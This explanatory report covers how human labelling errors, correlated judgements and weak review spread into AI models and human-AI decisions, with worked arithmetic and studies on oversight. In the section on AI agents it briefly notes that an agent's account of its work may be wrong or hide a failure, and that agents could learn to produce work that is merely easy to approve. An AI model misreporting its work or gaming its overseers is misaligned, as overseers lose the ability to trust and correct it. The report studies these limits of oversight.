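# How human judgement errors spread through AI systems and the decisions people make with them

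## How can a human error reach an AI system's output?

Most AI systems today use machine learning, in which a program (the model) adjusts itself until its answers fit a large set of examples, rather than following rules written by a programmer. People supply much of what those examples contain. They mark which scans show a tumour, which messages count as abuse, and which of two chatbot replies is better. Once a system is in use, people also often make the final decision on its recommendations. Human mistakes can enter at any of these stages, although developers and regulators also tend to see human involvement as a safeguard. A mistake made early can reappear in the system's output and look like a correct answer.

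The *ground truth* of a case is its correct answer, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A *label* is the answer attached to an example in a dataset, which developers treat as the ground truth when they train or test a model. Researchers often call the labels themselves "ground truth". *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of AI for dental imaging, avoids the term because using it assumes that the labels are correct, which a study of accuracy ought to check.

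### Where human judgement enters

The most familiar way for a human error to enter an AI system is through the labels on its training data. To train a model to find prostate cancer on MRI scans, a hospital needs scans on which somebody, often a radiologist, has already marked the cancer. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists' marks with tissue from the surgically removed prostates. The radiologists had missed some cancers, and the lesions they outlined had only about 75% of the volume that the tissue showed. Models trained on the radiologists' labels did worse than models trained on labels from the tissue. Software can also add labelling errors. Some large chest X-ray collections take their labels from programs that read radiologists' written reports, and *Limitations of Public Chest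 Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how such programs misinterpret negations ("no evidence of pneumonia") and hedged wording.

Developers of chatbots and other language models also ask people to rate the model's answers. Raters compare answers that the model has produced, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists reasons why ratings might go wrong in a consistent direction, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Raters may also know less about the task than the model does. For example, someone who only reads a piece of code may be unable to tell whether it will run.

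Other people meet the system after training, in joint human-AI decisions, where it recommends something and they decide whether to act on it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model in which a person has some information of their own, sees the AI's recommendation, and then chooses. For instance, a doctor has examined the patient, while the system draws on thousands of earlier records. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers and found that researchers use "human-AI team" for several quite different set-ups, but in many of them the AI proposes and the person accepts or rejects. A wrong recommendation then does harm only if the person accepts it, though they can also reject a right one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of a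 warning, without giving due weight to contrary information. It makes people more likely to miss the AI's errors.

People also create training data without meaning to. A doctor records a diagnosis to treat a patient, and years later a company trains a model on the records. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe a healthcare company that does this. Finding out what each patient had would cost too much, so the company trains on all the diagnoses, correct or not. It then scores the model by how often the model agrees with those same doctors. If the doctors have begun to consult the model, it also has some influence on the new diagnoses used in the next round of training.

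### Random and systematic error

The damage a mistake does at any of these points depends heavily on whether it has a pattern. A *random error* varies without a pattern from case to case and from judge to judge, as when a tired doctor clicks the wrong box. A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, so more data does not average it out.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make the distinction precise by treating labelling as a kind of measurement, much as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. In their basic model a label is a sum of four terms:

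label = ground truth + difficulty of the case + habits of the labeller + slip of the moment

The difficulty term covers blurred images and ambiguous sentences, which can mislead even careful and skilled people. To illustrate the labeller's habits, Chew and colleagues imagine someone without medical knowledge who checks the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, and marks it false on two occasions. In their example of a momentary slip, the same person marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true one day and false another, perhaps through fatigue.

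When a developer averages many people's labels for the same case, their random slips cancel out. Their habits cancel only to the extent that they differ, so if the labellers all went through the same training, whatever it taught them wrongly stays in the average. Error caused by the case's difficulty stays too, because it pushes everyone in the same direction. Agreement among labellers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since ten people can agree because they are right or because the same thing misled them all. Systematic label errors also degrade a model's results more than random ones do, as they did in the heart-ultrasound experiments of *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026).

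All this assumes that a case has one right answer. Chew and colleagues develop a second version of their model for tasks such as spotting hate speech, where two labellers may disagree and both have defensible views. Disease is a clearer example of a case with one right answer, because the patient either has it or does not.

### A worked example

A hospital's doctors label 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease. They label every healthy scan correctly, but they miss 20 of the diseased ones, all of one faint type that they never learned to recognise. The labels therefore record 80 diseased scans and 920 healthy ones.

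A developer now trains a model that reproduces these labels perfectly. The usual accuracy test keeps some of the labelled scans out of training and counts how often the model's answers match their labels. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it can't detect the doctors' errors, because the same doctors labelled the test scans with the same gap in their knowledge. The model therefore scores 100%, even though it finds only 80 of the 100 diseased scans and 20 of the 920 patients it clears are ill.

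The test can even favour the worse model. Imagine a rival that somehow detects all 100 cases and raises no false alarms:

| | Model that reproduces the labels | Model that finds every case |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the doctors' labels | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| False alarms according to the labels | 0 | 20 |
| Diseased scans found | 80 of 100 (80%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

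A developer who had only the first two rows would pick the model on the left. The same thing can happen with particular groups of patients. *TRIAGE*, a work on assessing clinical AI, warns that a model may look inaccurate for a group that doctors have underdiagnosed, and that another may look accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias.

Next, the hospital asks a doctor to check every result before it takes effect. If she shares the blind spot, she also sees nothing wrong in the 20 faint scans, and the hospital still finds 80 cases. Suppose instead that she is just as accurate overall, still missing one diseased scan in five, but her misses are unrelated to the model's. She would then catch about 16 of the 20 cases the model missed, and if she leaves its correct findings alone, they would find about 96 cases together.

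The difference between them is *correlated errors*, which are errors that two judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. In the framework of Amin and colleagues, the value of a second source of information is the best that the two sources can achieve together minus what the first achieves alone. This value is close to zero when the second source mostly repeats the first. The framework is about an AI that advises a person, but the same subtraction applies equally well to a person who checks an AI. It also builds on evidence that people neglect this overlap and treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. The doctor with the blind spot may therefore become more confident after a faint scan that the patient is healthy, although the model's agreement gave her no new information.

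### How common is such a test?

Dental imaging closely resembles the example of the invented hospital. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In a study of jaws from human cadavers that used tissue examination to establish where disease was present, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the disease, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. The misses follow a pattern, with small lesions and those inside spongy bone most likely to stay hidden. Yet of the 44 AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary identified, 33 judged the model against a human reading of the same image the model received, and one did not report the source of its labels. Only six used an independent standard suited to detecting disease that is already present. The reviewers stress that the 44 studies are not a representative sample of the field.

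To see how much such a test could hide, Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what would follow if a model depended on the disease only through the human label. They use *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases that a test finds:

true sensitivity = (sensitivity against the labels × sensitivity of the labels) + (false alarm rate against the labels × share of disease that the labels miss)

For the hospital, this gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2, or 80%. For a dental model with a reported sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, trained on labels that catch 27% of the disease, it gives about 26%. That figure describes a scenario, and a real model could do better or worse. It might detect signs in the image that human readers ignore, or it might flag the cases they miss even less often than its false alarm rate implies. Comparing the model's output with the readers' labels can't show which is true,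 because the labels leave out the cases needed to tell.

One commercial dental system has been evaluated in both kinds of test. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same X-rays. In another study, it was 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans that two specialists read without knowing the other results, while clinicians reached 65.3%. The first study covered only 60 teeth and the second 339, and they also differed in patients and design, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the choice of standard.

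In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) demonstrate this more directly by deliberately putting the same systematic label errors into both the training data and the data for checking the model. The models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. Cook and Klawa come from industry and describe the set-up only briefly, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the mechanism, which is the same as in the hospital case.

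Only evidence the labellers lacked, such as a tissue sample, a better scan, or the patient's later outcome, can expose the gap. Hiding the model's answer from the human reader is a sensible precaution against copying, but neither the reader nor the model can detect a lesion that the image doesn't show.

### Human judgement in alignment training

A tissue sample can settle an argument about a scan. Fewer such checks exist for the replies and actions of general-purpose AI systems, whose developers want them to behave as people would prefer. The name for that challenge is *alignment*. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from AISI, argue that alignment is largely a problem about people, because human judgement matters at every stage of the training process. People curate the data, express the preferences from which models learn, audit the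 finished systems and oversee them at work. Researchers have nonetheless paid little attention to how good these judgements are. The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- Judgement is biased and sensitive to context. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point to research in which an irrelevant extra option changes what people prefer, or a number that they have just seen skews their estimates.
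- Values are plural and contested, so two conscientious raters can want different things from the same system.
- People have limited attention and throughput, while AI systems produce ever more behaviour for them to monitor.
- People have a limited capacity for counterfactual reasoning, that is, for working out what would have happened had the system acted differently.
- Verification stops where the verifier's expertise stops, as with the rater who cannot tell whether the code will run.

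Different causes of rater error call for different remedies. Hiring more raters would ease a shortage of attention. It would do much less about a bias that most people share, or a flaw that no rater has the expertise to see, because the new raters would tend to make mistakes on the same cases. When raters disagree about what a system ought to do, it may be unclear what counts as an error, since there may be no single correct answer.

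## Why are people assumed to be needed for AI systems to work as intended?

Despite these weaknesses in human judgement, hospitals, companies and governments want people to supervise AI systems. They expect people to catch the system's errors, supply context and values it lacks, and answer for the result. Researchers can test whether people catch errors by counting mistakes with and without a reviewer. Even if reviewers didn't reduce mistakes, there might still be a case for having a person who is responsible for the result.

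### The human in the loop

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces this assumption to a 1960 paper by J.C.R. Licklider, an American computing pioneer who imagined people and computers as close partners. People would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart described the computer as a tool that extends a person's abilities, rather than a partner. Designers still argue about which view is better, but in both, a person decides what counts as a good answer. This was hardly controversial in 1960, because computers could only solve problems that people had already formulated.

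People's involvement in AI systems is now usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that merges several traditions, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). In aviation, the person monitors an automated system to prevent harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the person authorises an action before it goes ahead, and in machine learning, the person gives feedback that improves the model. Someone who uses an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps without instructions for each) may now do all of these jobs at once, although they are quite different. For example, feedback is still useful an hour later, but someone preventing harm has to notice the problem in time.

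One reason to have people check for errors is that AI systems perform unevenly. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems excelled at some difficult tasks and failed at simpler ones. The failures change as models improve, but as long as performance is uneven, someone who is less accurate overall may still be right in a case where the system is wrong. Testing before release can't find every such case because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, developers build agents to cope with situations that nobody has listed in advance.

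In medicine, a person might know things that a system doesn't. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who note that trials and guidelines lean towards the kinds of patients researchers have studied. A patient may have several illnesses, or may care more about staying out of hospital than about the outcome the trial measured. The standard treatment can then be a poor choice even if the diagnosis is correct. Parsons and Rodman add that when a doctor departs from the standard treatment, someone has to answer for it.

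### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union has turned this expectation into a legal duty. Its AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 14 deals with human oversight of them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who carry it out must be able to:

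- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

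The AI Act is unusual in naming a cognitive bias, but its wording requires less than it might seem to, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still follow bad advice. The main criticism in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision, is that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the organisation that uses a system decides how many cases a reviewer must clear in an hour, and the company that built the system may have no say.

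None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Human review is also a popular safeguard in the United States. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default answer to concerns about government use of AI, both in the White House's policy framework and in new state legislation.

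### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

A law can give a reviewer the power to override an AI system's decisions, but the effect on accuracy depends on which outputs the reviewer overrides.

The arithmetic is simplest for a task with a yes/no answer, because overturning a wrong output then always makes it right, and overturning a right output always makes it wrong. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. The reviewer overturns a share *r* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. Then:

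team error = (1 − a)(1 − r) + a × f

The first part counts the AI's mistakes that the reviewer lets through, and the second counts the right answers that the reviewer spoils. Without a reviewer the error would be 1 − a, so review helps only if:

r × (1 − a) > a × f

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of its 100 mistakes. If the reviewer also overturns 3% of the right answers, that adds 27 errors, and the team makes 77 errors instead of the AI's 100. If the reviewer overturns 6%, that adds 54 errors, and the team makes 104, more than the AI alone, even though the reviewer still catches half of the mistakes and leaves 94% of the right answers unchanged.

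Dividing both sides of the condition by f and by (1 − a) gives another way to read it: r/f must be greater than a/(1 − a), which is the odds that the AI is right. An AI that is right 90% of the time has odds of nine to one, so its reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves:

| Accuracy of the AI | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong output than a right one | Share of right outputs that a reviewer who catches half the mistakes can overturn before review does harm |
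|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. A hospital might accept several false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, and so keep a reviewer who increases the total number of errors but prevents the worst ones.

Skill at the task isn't quite enough for a reviewer to help the team make fewer errors than either the reviewer or the AI would alone. The reviewer also has to know when to trust the AI. If they always substitute their own answer, the team's error rate is the same as theirs, and if they never overturn the AI's answer, it is the same as the AI's.

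### Why independence matters

As the hospital example showed, a second judge helps less when the two judges' errors are correlated. If each errs at a rate *p*, and *c* is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then:

share of cases on which both err = p² + c × p × (1 − p)

If two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%.

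On a yes/no task, two judges who are both wrong give the same answer, so comparing their answers does not expose the error. If a hospital sent every disagreement between doctor and AI for a further test that always settled the matter, only the errors they share would remain. These would make up 1% of cases if their errors were independent and 5.5% if they were correlated. Correlation would therefore leave the hospital with more than five times as many errors, even though neither the doctor nor the AI had become less accurate. The hospital might not notice, because the two would disagree on only 9% of cases instead of 18%, and fewer disagreements could easily look like an improvement.

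The same calculation applies to the EU's two-person check for biometric identification. Requiring the officers to confirm a match separately should stop one from copying the other. But they can still make the same mistake if they both look at the same blurred photograph and know that the system has reported a match. People who see an AI's answer before forming their own view tend to move towards it.

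### What experiments found up to 2023

The most comprehensive early test of whether people and AI do better together is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). This meta-analysis screened 5,126 papers and statistically pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 of them, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

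Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. This is Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. But the combinations did somewhat worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with an effect size of −0.23. MIT Sloan, the business school where the research took place, commented in an article on the study that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

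The averages hide large differences between situations:

| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone did better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

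The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, though the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The largest contrast is between the last two rows, and an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss helps explain it. Participants saw an AI's predictions in several tasks with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, and together they reached 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the reviewer formula, people spoiled four more answers than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled for every 100 birds. The AI was equally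 accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pooled results fit this hypothesis but don't test it directly.

More than 95% of the combinations left the final decision to a person, so the results are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The experiments also varied widely, and what researchers choose to study in a laboratory may not resemble ordinary use. Publication bias is a less likely explanation, because journals would presumably have favoured studies in which the combination did well. The bigger limitation now is that the AI systems tested are several generations old, so the figures are best read as a record of the early 2020s. Tong's 2026 review still describes the same split, with losses in decisions and gains in creating content,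 as a "performance paradox".

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The reviewer formula supports a weaker claim, that a better model can leave the team further behind the AI alone. Suppose the reviewer still catches half the AI's mistakes and spoils 6% of its right answers when the AI improves from 90% to 99% accuracy. The team's error rate falls from 10.4% to about 6.4%, but the AI alone would now err on only 1% of cases. Most of the team's remaining errors are right answers that the reviewer spoiled. For the team's error rate to rise, the reviewer would also have to become less careful or less skilled as the AI improved.

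### When the AI alone does better than doctors

Combinations of people and AI did worst when the AI was better than the person, and that situation has become common in at least one field. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, published in *Science* in April 2026. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care, in experiments that included real emergency cases.

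In October 2026 Microsoft followed with a larger gap. The system that it presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), called MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that ask questions, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses. It started each case with only the patient's first complaint and had to request everything else. A separate AI, the "gatekeeper", answered from the case record. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

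| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% correct | 36.1% correct |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% correct | 46.8% correct |

The physicians could consult reference materials, and the tests they chose would have cost two to three times as much. But they were generalists working alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that such complex cases usually go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft left out of the comparison. Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model, since GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the complex cases without the coordinating system.

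The study compared AI alone with physicians alone, so it doesn't show what a physician could add by checking the AI. MAI-DxO got about 51 of the 304 complex cases wrong, or roughly one for every five it got right. To improve accuracy, a physician reviewing its diagnoses would therefore have to correct wrong ones at more than about five times the rate at which they replaced right ones. Correcting is also harder here than on a yes/no task, because the physician must find the right diagnosis as well as reject the wrong one. Still, a physician who erred on different cases might have corrected some of the 51.

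Clinicians had also done part of the work before the experiment began, because the gatekeeper's answers came from records they had compiled from their own examinations and tests. A simulation built on such records can't show how well the system would get the same information from a frightened or confused patient.

### Does oversight have the conditions it needs?

Critics of human oversight doubt that the typical reviewer is in a position to be capable and attentive, though they mostly accept that such a reviewer would be useful. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when people use phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They cite Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that human oversight policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He worries that such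 policies allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

The law can encourage organisations to add people to automated processes. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection regulation cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Adding a person, however little that person does, may take an organisation's decisions outside those protections.

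There is also an economic reason to expect superficial oversight. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains that an additional AI output costs very little, but holding someone properly to account for it requires attention to the particular case. A reviewer who has to clear 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Organisations can then appear responsible by having a person sign off on decisions that nobody has really examined. Spatola calls this confusing human presence with human judgement, and argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for officials to defer to the system.

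Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents make all this much worse. Users are supposed to oversee the agent, but they also want it to finish the job. The agent asks for permission so often that many users stop reading what they approve. To check its work properly, they would have to follow its plans, its use of other software and its written reasoning, which together produce text faster than anyone can read it. Even then, the agent's account of its own work may be wrong or may conceal a failure.

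Mitchell and colleagues base their central argument on the "ironies of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less they know about what is going on, so people are least prepared to take over in the rare emergencies when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This would supply the missing step in the argument that better models could produce worse outcomes, since reviewers would become worse at catching mistakes as the AI improved. The evidence from older forms of automation goes back decades, but the evidence they cite for agents in particular is still early. It includes developers' own reports of boredom and inattention, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

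Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They say that better explanations and activity logs would help but not solve the problem, because reading them takes attention that the overseer has run out of. Others expect oversight to become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown this to be achievable, and that training agents on the approvals of tired overseers could teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve.

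*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people can't approve every action an agent takes. It recommends reserving human decisions for defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. This fits the reviewer formula, since someone reviewing a reliable agent has fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to change wrongly. Bainbridge's irony still applies, though, because a person who rarely has to step in may be badly out of practice when needed.

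Organisations can test how good their reviewers are. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, which in effect measures *r*. Rechecking the outputs that the reviewer overturned would help to estimate *f*. Article 14 sets no minimum for either.

### Responsibility without a gain in accuracy

Parsons and Rodman base their defence of the doctor's lasting role on accountability, so it doesn't depend on doctors catching errors. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis and will keep improving. But deciding what to do about a diagnosis means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that this choice has no single correct answer. If so, the reviewer formula doesn't apply, because it needs outputs that are either right or wrong. In their view, someone who will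 have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that has nothing to lose.

That last point is a claim about how people behave, which Parsons and Rodman offer as an argument rather than an experimental finding. They also say, as quoted by UVA Research News, that a doctor's ownership of a decision is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. The official with 72 seconds per case doesn't meet that condition, so the appeal to responsibility doesn't justify the kind of oversight that the critics attack. At most it justifies giving a decision to someone with the time, knowledge and authority to make it.

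If a person must make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, the AI cannot decide alone, so the useful comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. Overall, people clearly did better with AI than without it in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

Parsons and Rodman's position also suggests dividing the work differently, with AI taking on more of the diagnosis while doctor and patient choose the treatment. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise recommend giving AI only the parts of a task it is clearly better at. Only three of their 106 experiments had assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance. These three showed a small average gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss.

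## How do errors in human labels and past decisions become a model's errors?

Many of the mistakes a reviewer has to catch were already in the training data. Because training is a statistical procedure, we can work out which human errors a model will average out and which it will copy or make worse.

### What a classifier estimates

A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "diseased" and "healthy". Most classifiers estimate a probability for each category and choose the most likely one. Training compares the model's answers only with the labels, so the model estimates the probability that a scan like this one is labelled "diseased", whereas a hospital would like to know the probability that a patient with that scan has the disease.

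On a yes/no task a simple formula connects the two. Take all the cases that look the same to the model. Let *p* be the share that are truly positive and *q* the share with a positive label. If labellers miss a share *m* of the positives and wrongly mark a share *w* of the negatives, then:

q = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × w

With enough data, a flexible model's estimate approaches q, whatever p may be.

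Suppose first that the errors are purely random, so that every label has the same chance *e* of flipping to the wrong answer. Then m and w both equal e, and the formula becomes:

q − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below 50%, the more likely true answer is still the more likely label. For example, if 80% of the patients with a certain kind of scan are ill and 30% of labels flip, 62% of the labels will read "diseased", and a model that picks the more likely label will still pick the right one. This is a well-known result for yes/no tasks, and *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends it to deep neural networks. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this "immunity", because a developer can ignore such errors and still end up with the best decision rule.

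Even random errors do some harm. In the example, they shrank the lean towards the right answer from 30 points to 12, so the model needs more data to detect it. They also distort the model's probabilities, which matters when the cut-off isn't one half. A hospital might want to recall every patient with at least a 10% chance of disease. With 30% of labels flipped, q can't fall below 30%, so the hospital would recall everyone.

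Some training methods lack this immunity. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 proof that one family of simple methods can perform close to random guessing under symmetric flips. Large networks have a different weakness because they can memorise labels. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) points out that they can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly.

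### Errors tied to a kind of case

Suppose instead that every patient whose scan shows a certain faint type of lesion is ill, but doctors miss 60% of these lesions. Then p is 100% but q is 40%. The likelier label is "healthy", so a model that chooses the likelier label clears all of these patients, whereas the doctors found 40% of them.

More data makes this worse. If a model takes the majority label among the training scans of the faint type, that label will be "healthy" about 68% of the time with five such scans, about 98% with 101, and practically 100% with 1,001. The model gets the answer right only if most of the scans in its sample happen to be labelled correctly, and this becomes less likely as the sample grows.

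No training method can tell from the labels alone whether they are wrong. In one hospital, all the patients with a certain kind of scan might be ill, with doctors missing 60% of them. In another, 60% of the patients with that kind of scan might be healthy, with every label correct. Both hospitals would produce the same data. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves more generally that when the chance of a label error depends on the case, the worst-case error of any method cannot fall below a level proportional to the amount of label error. Training as if every label were correct already comes as close to that level, in terms of the amount of label error, as any method can, so a more elaborate technique has little to gain unless it uses outside information or an assumption about how the labellers went wrong. The same reasoning applies to the preference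 ratings that train chatbots, where the label is a rater's choice between two answers.

### How a slight lean becomes a rule

In the faint lesions example, the model does worse than its labellers because it has to give a single answer. A much smaller imbalance in the labels can have the same effect. Suppose that people label pictures of faces as "sad" or "happy", that 53% of the labels are "sad", and that the pictures give the model no useful information. The model would reproduce the imbalance exactly if it reported a 53% probability of "sad" for each picture, but if it has to give a single answer, it will answer "sad" every time.

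Training rewards a model for always answering "sad" because that matches 53% of the labels, while answering "sad" for a random 53% of pictures would match only about 50% (0.53² + 0.47²).

Most data fall between this extreme and perfectly clear labels. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, 35 look sad, 35 look happy and 30 are ambiguous. People mislabel equally many of the sad and happy pictures, so these errors cancel in the total. They label 18 of the ambiguous pictures "sad", which makes 53 "sad" labels overall. A model that chooses the more likely label for each kind of picture answers "sad" for the 35 sad pictures and all 30 ambiguous ones, or 65 in total. The increase from 53 to 65 comes entirely from the ambiguous pictures, where the evidence is weak.

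### From people to a network and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found this amplification in a model trained on real people's labels, then tested whether the model would change other people's judgements. Its studies had 1,401 participants in total.

In the first study, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and decided whether the faces were on average "more sad" or "more happy". The faces were computer blends of a sad and a happy expression, so Glickman and Sharot knew the correct answer for each group. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias was small but statistically significant, and it was strongest at the start.

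Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, again half of them sadder. It classified 65% as "more sad". To find out why, they trained the same kind of network on three other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Correct labels | Excess of "more sad" labels | Network's accuracy | Network's excess of "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
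| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The last three sets of labels are equally biased towards "more sad", but they contain different amounts of information about the faces. Random labels contain none, and the network trained on them chose "more sad" every time, as expected from the arithmetic. The network trained on nearly perfect labels reproduced the bias without increasing it.

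The network trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than the people, at 66% against 63%, but its bias was five times as large. Training had apparently averaged out some of their random mistakes and strengthened the tendencies they shared. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement. The network would have looked better still, at 69%, if the developer had scored it against human labels instead of the correct answers.

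Next, 50 new participants did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias toward "more sad" rather than copying it case by case.

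Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. These participants studied the first participants' answers, then called 54.8% of new groups of faces "more sad", which was not significantly different from the first participants' rate. Another 50 people then saw the second participants' answers, and their own share of "more sad" answers went from 50.6% to 51.5%, a change that could be due to chance.

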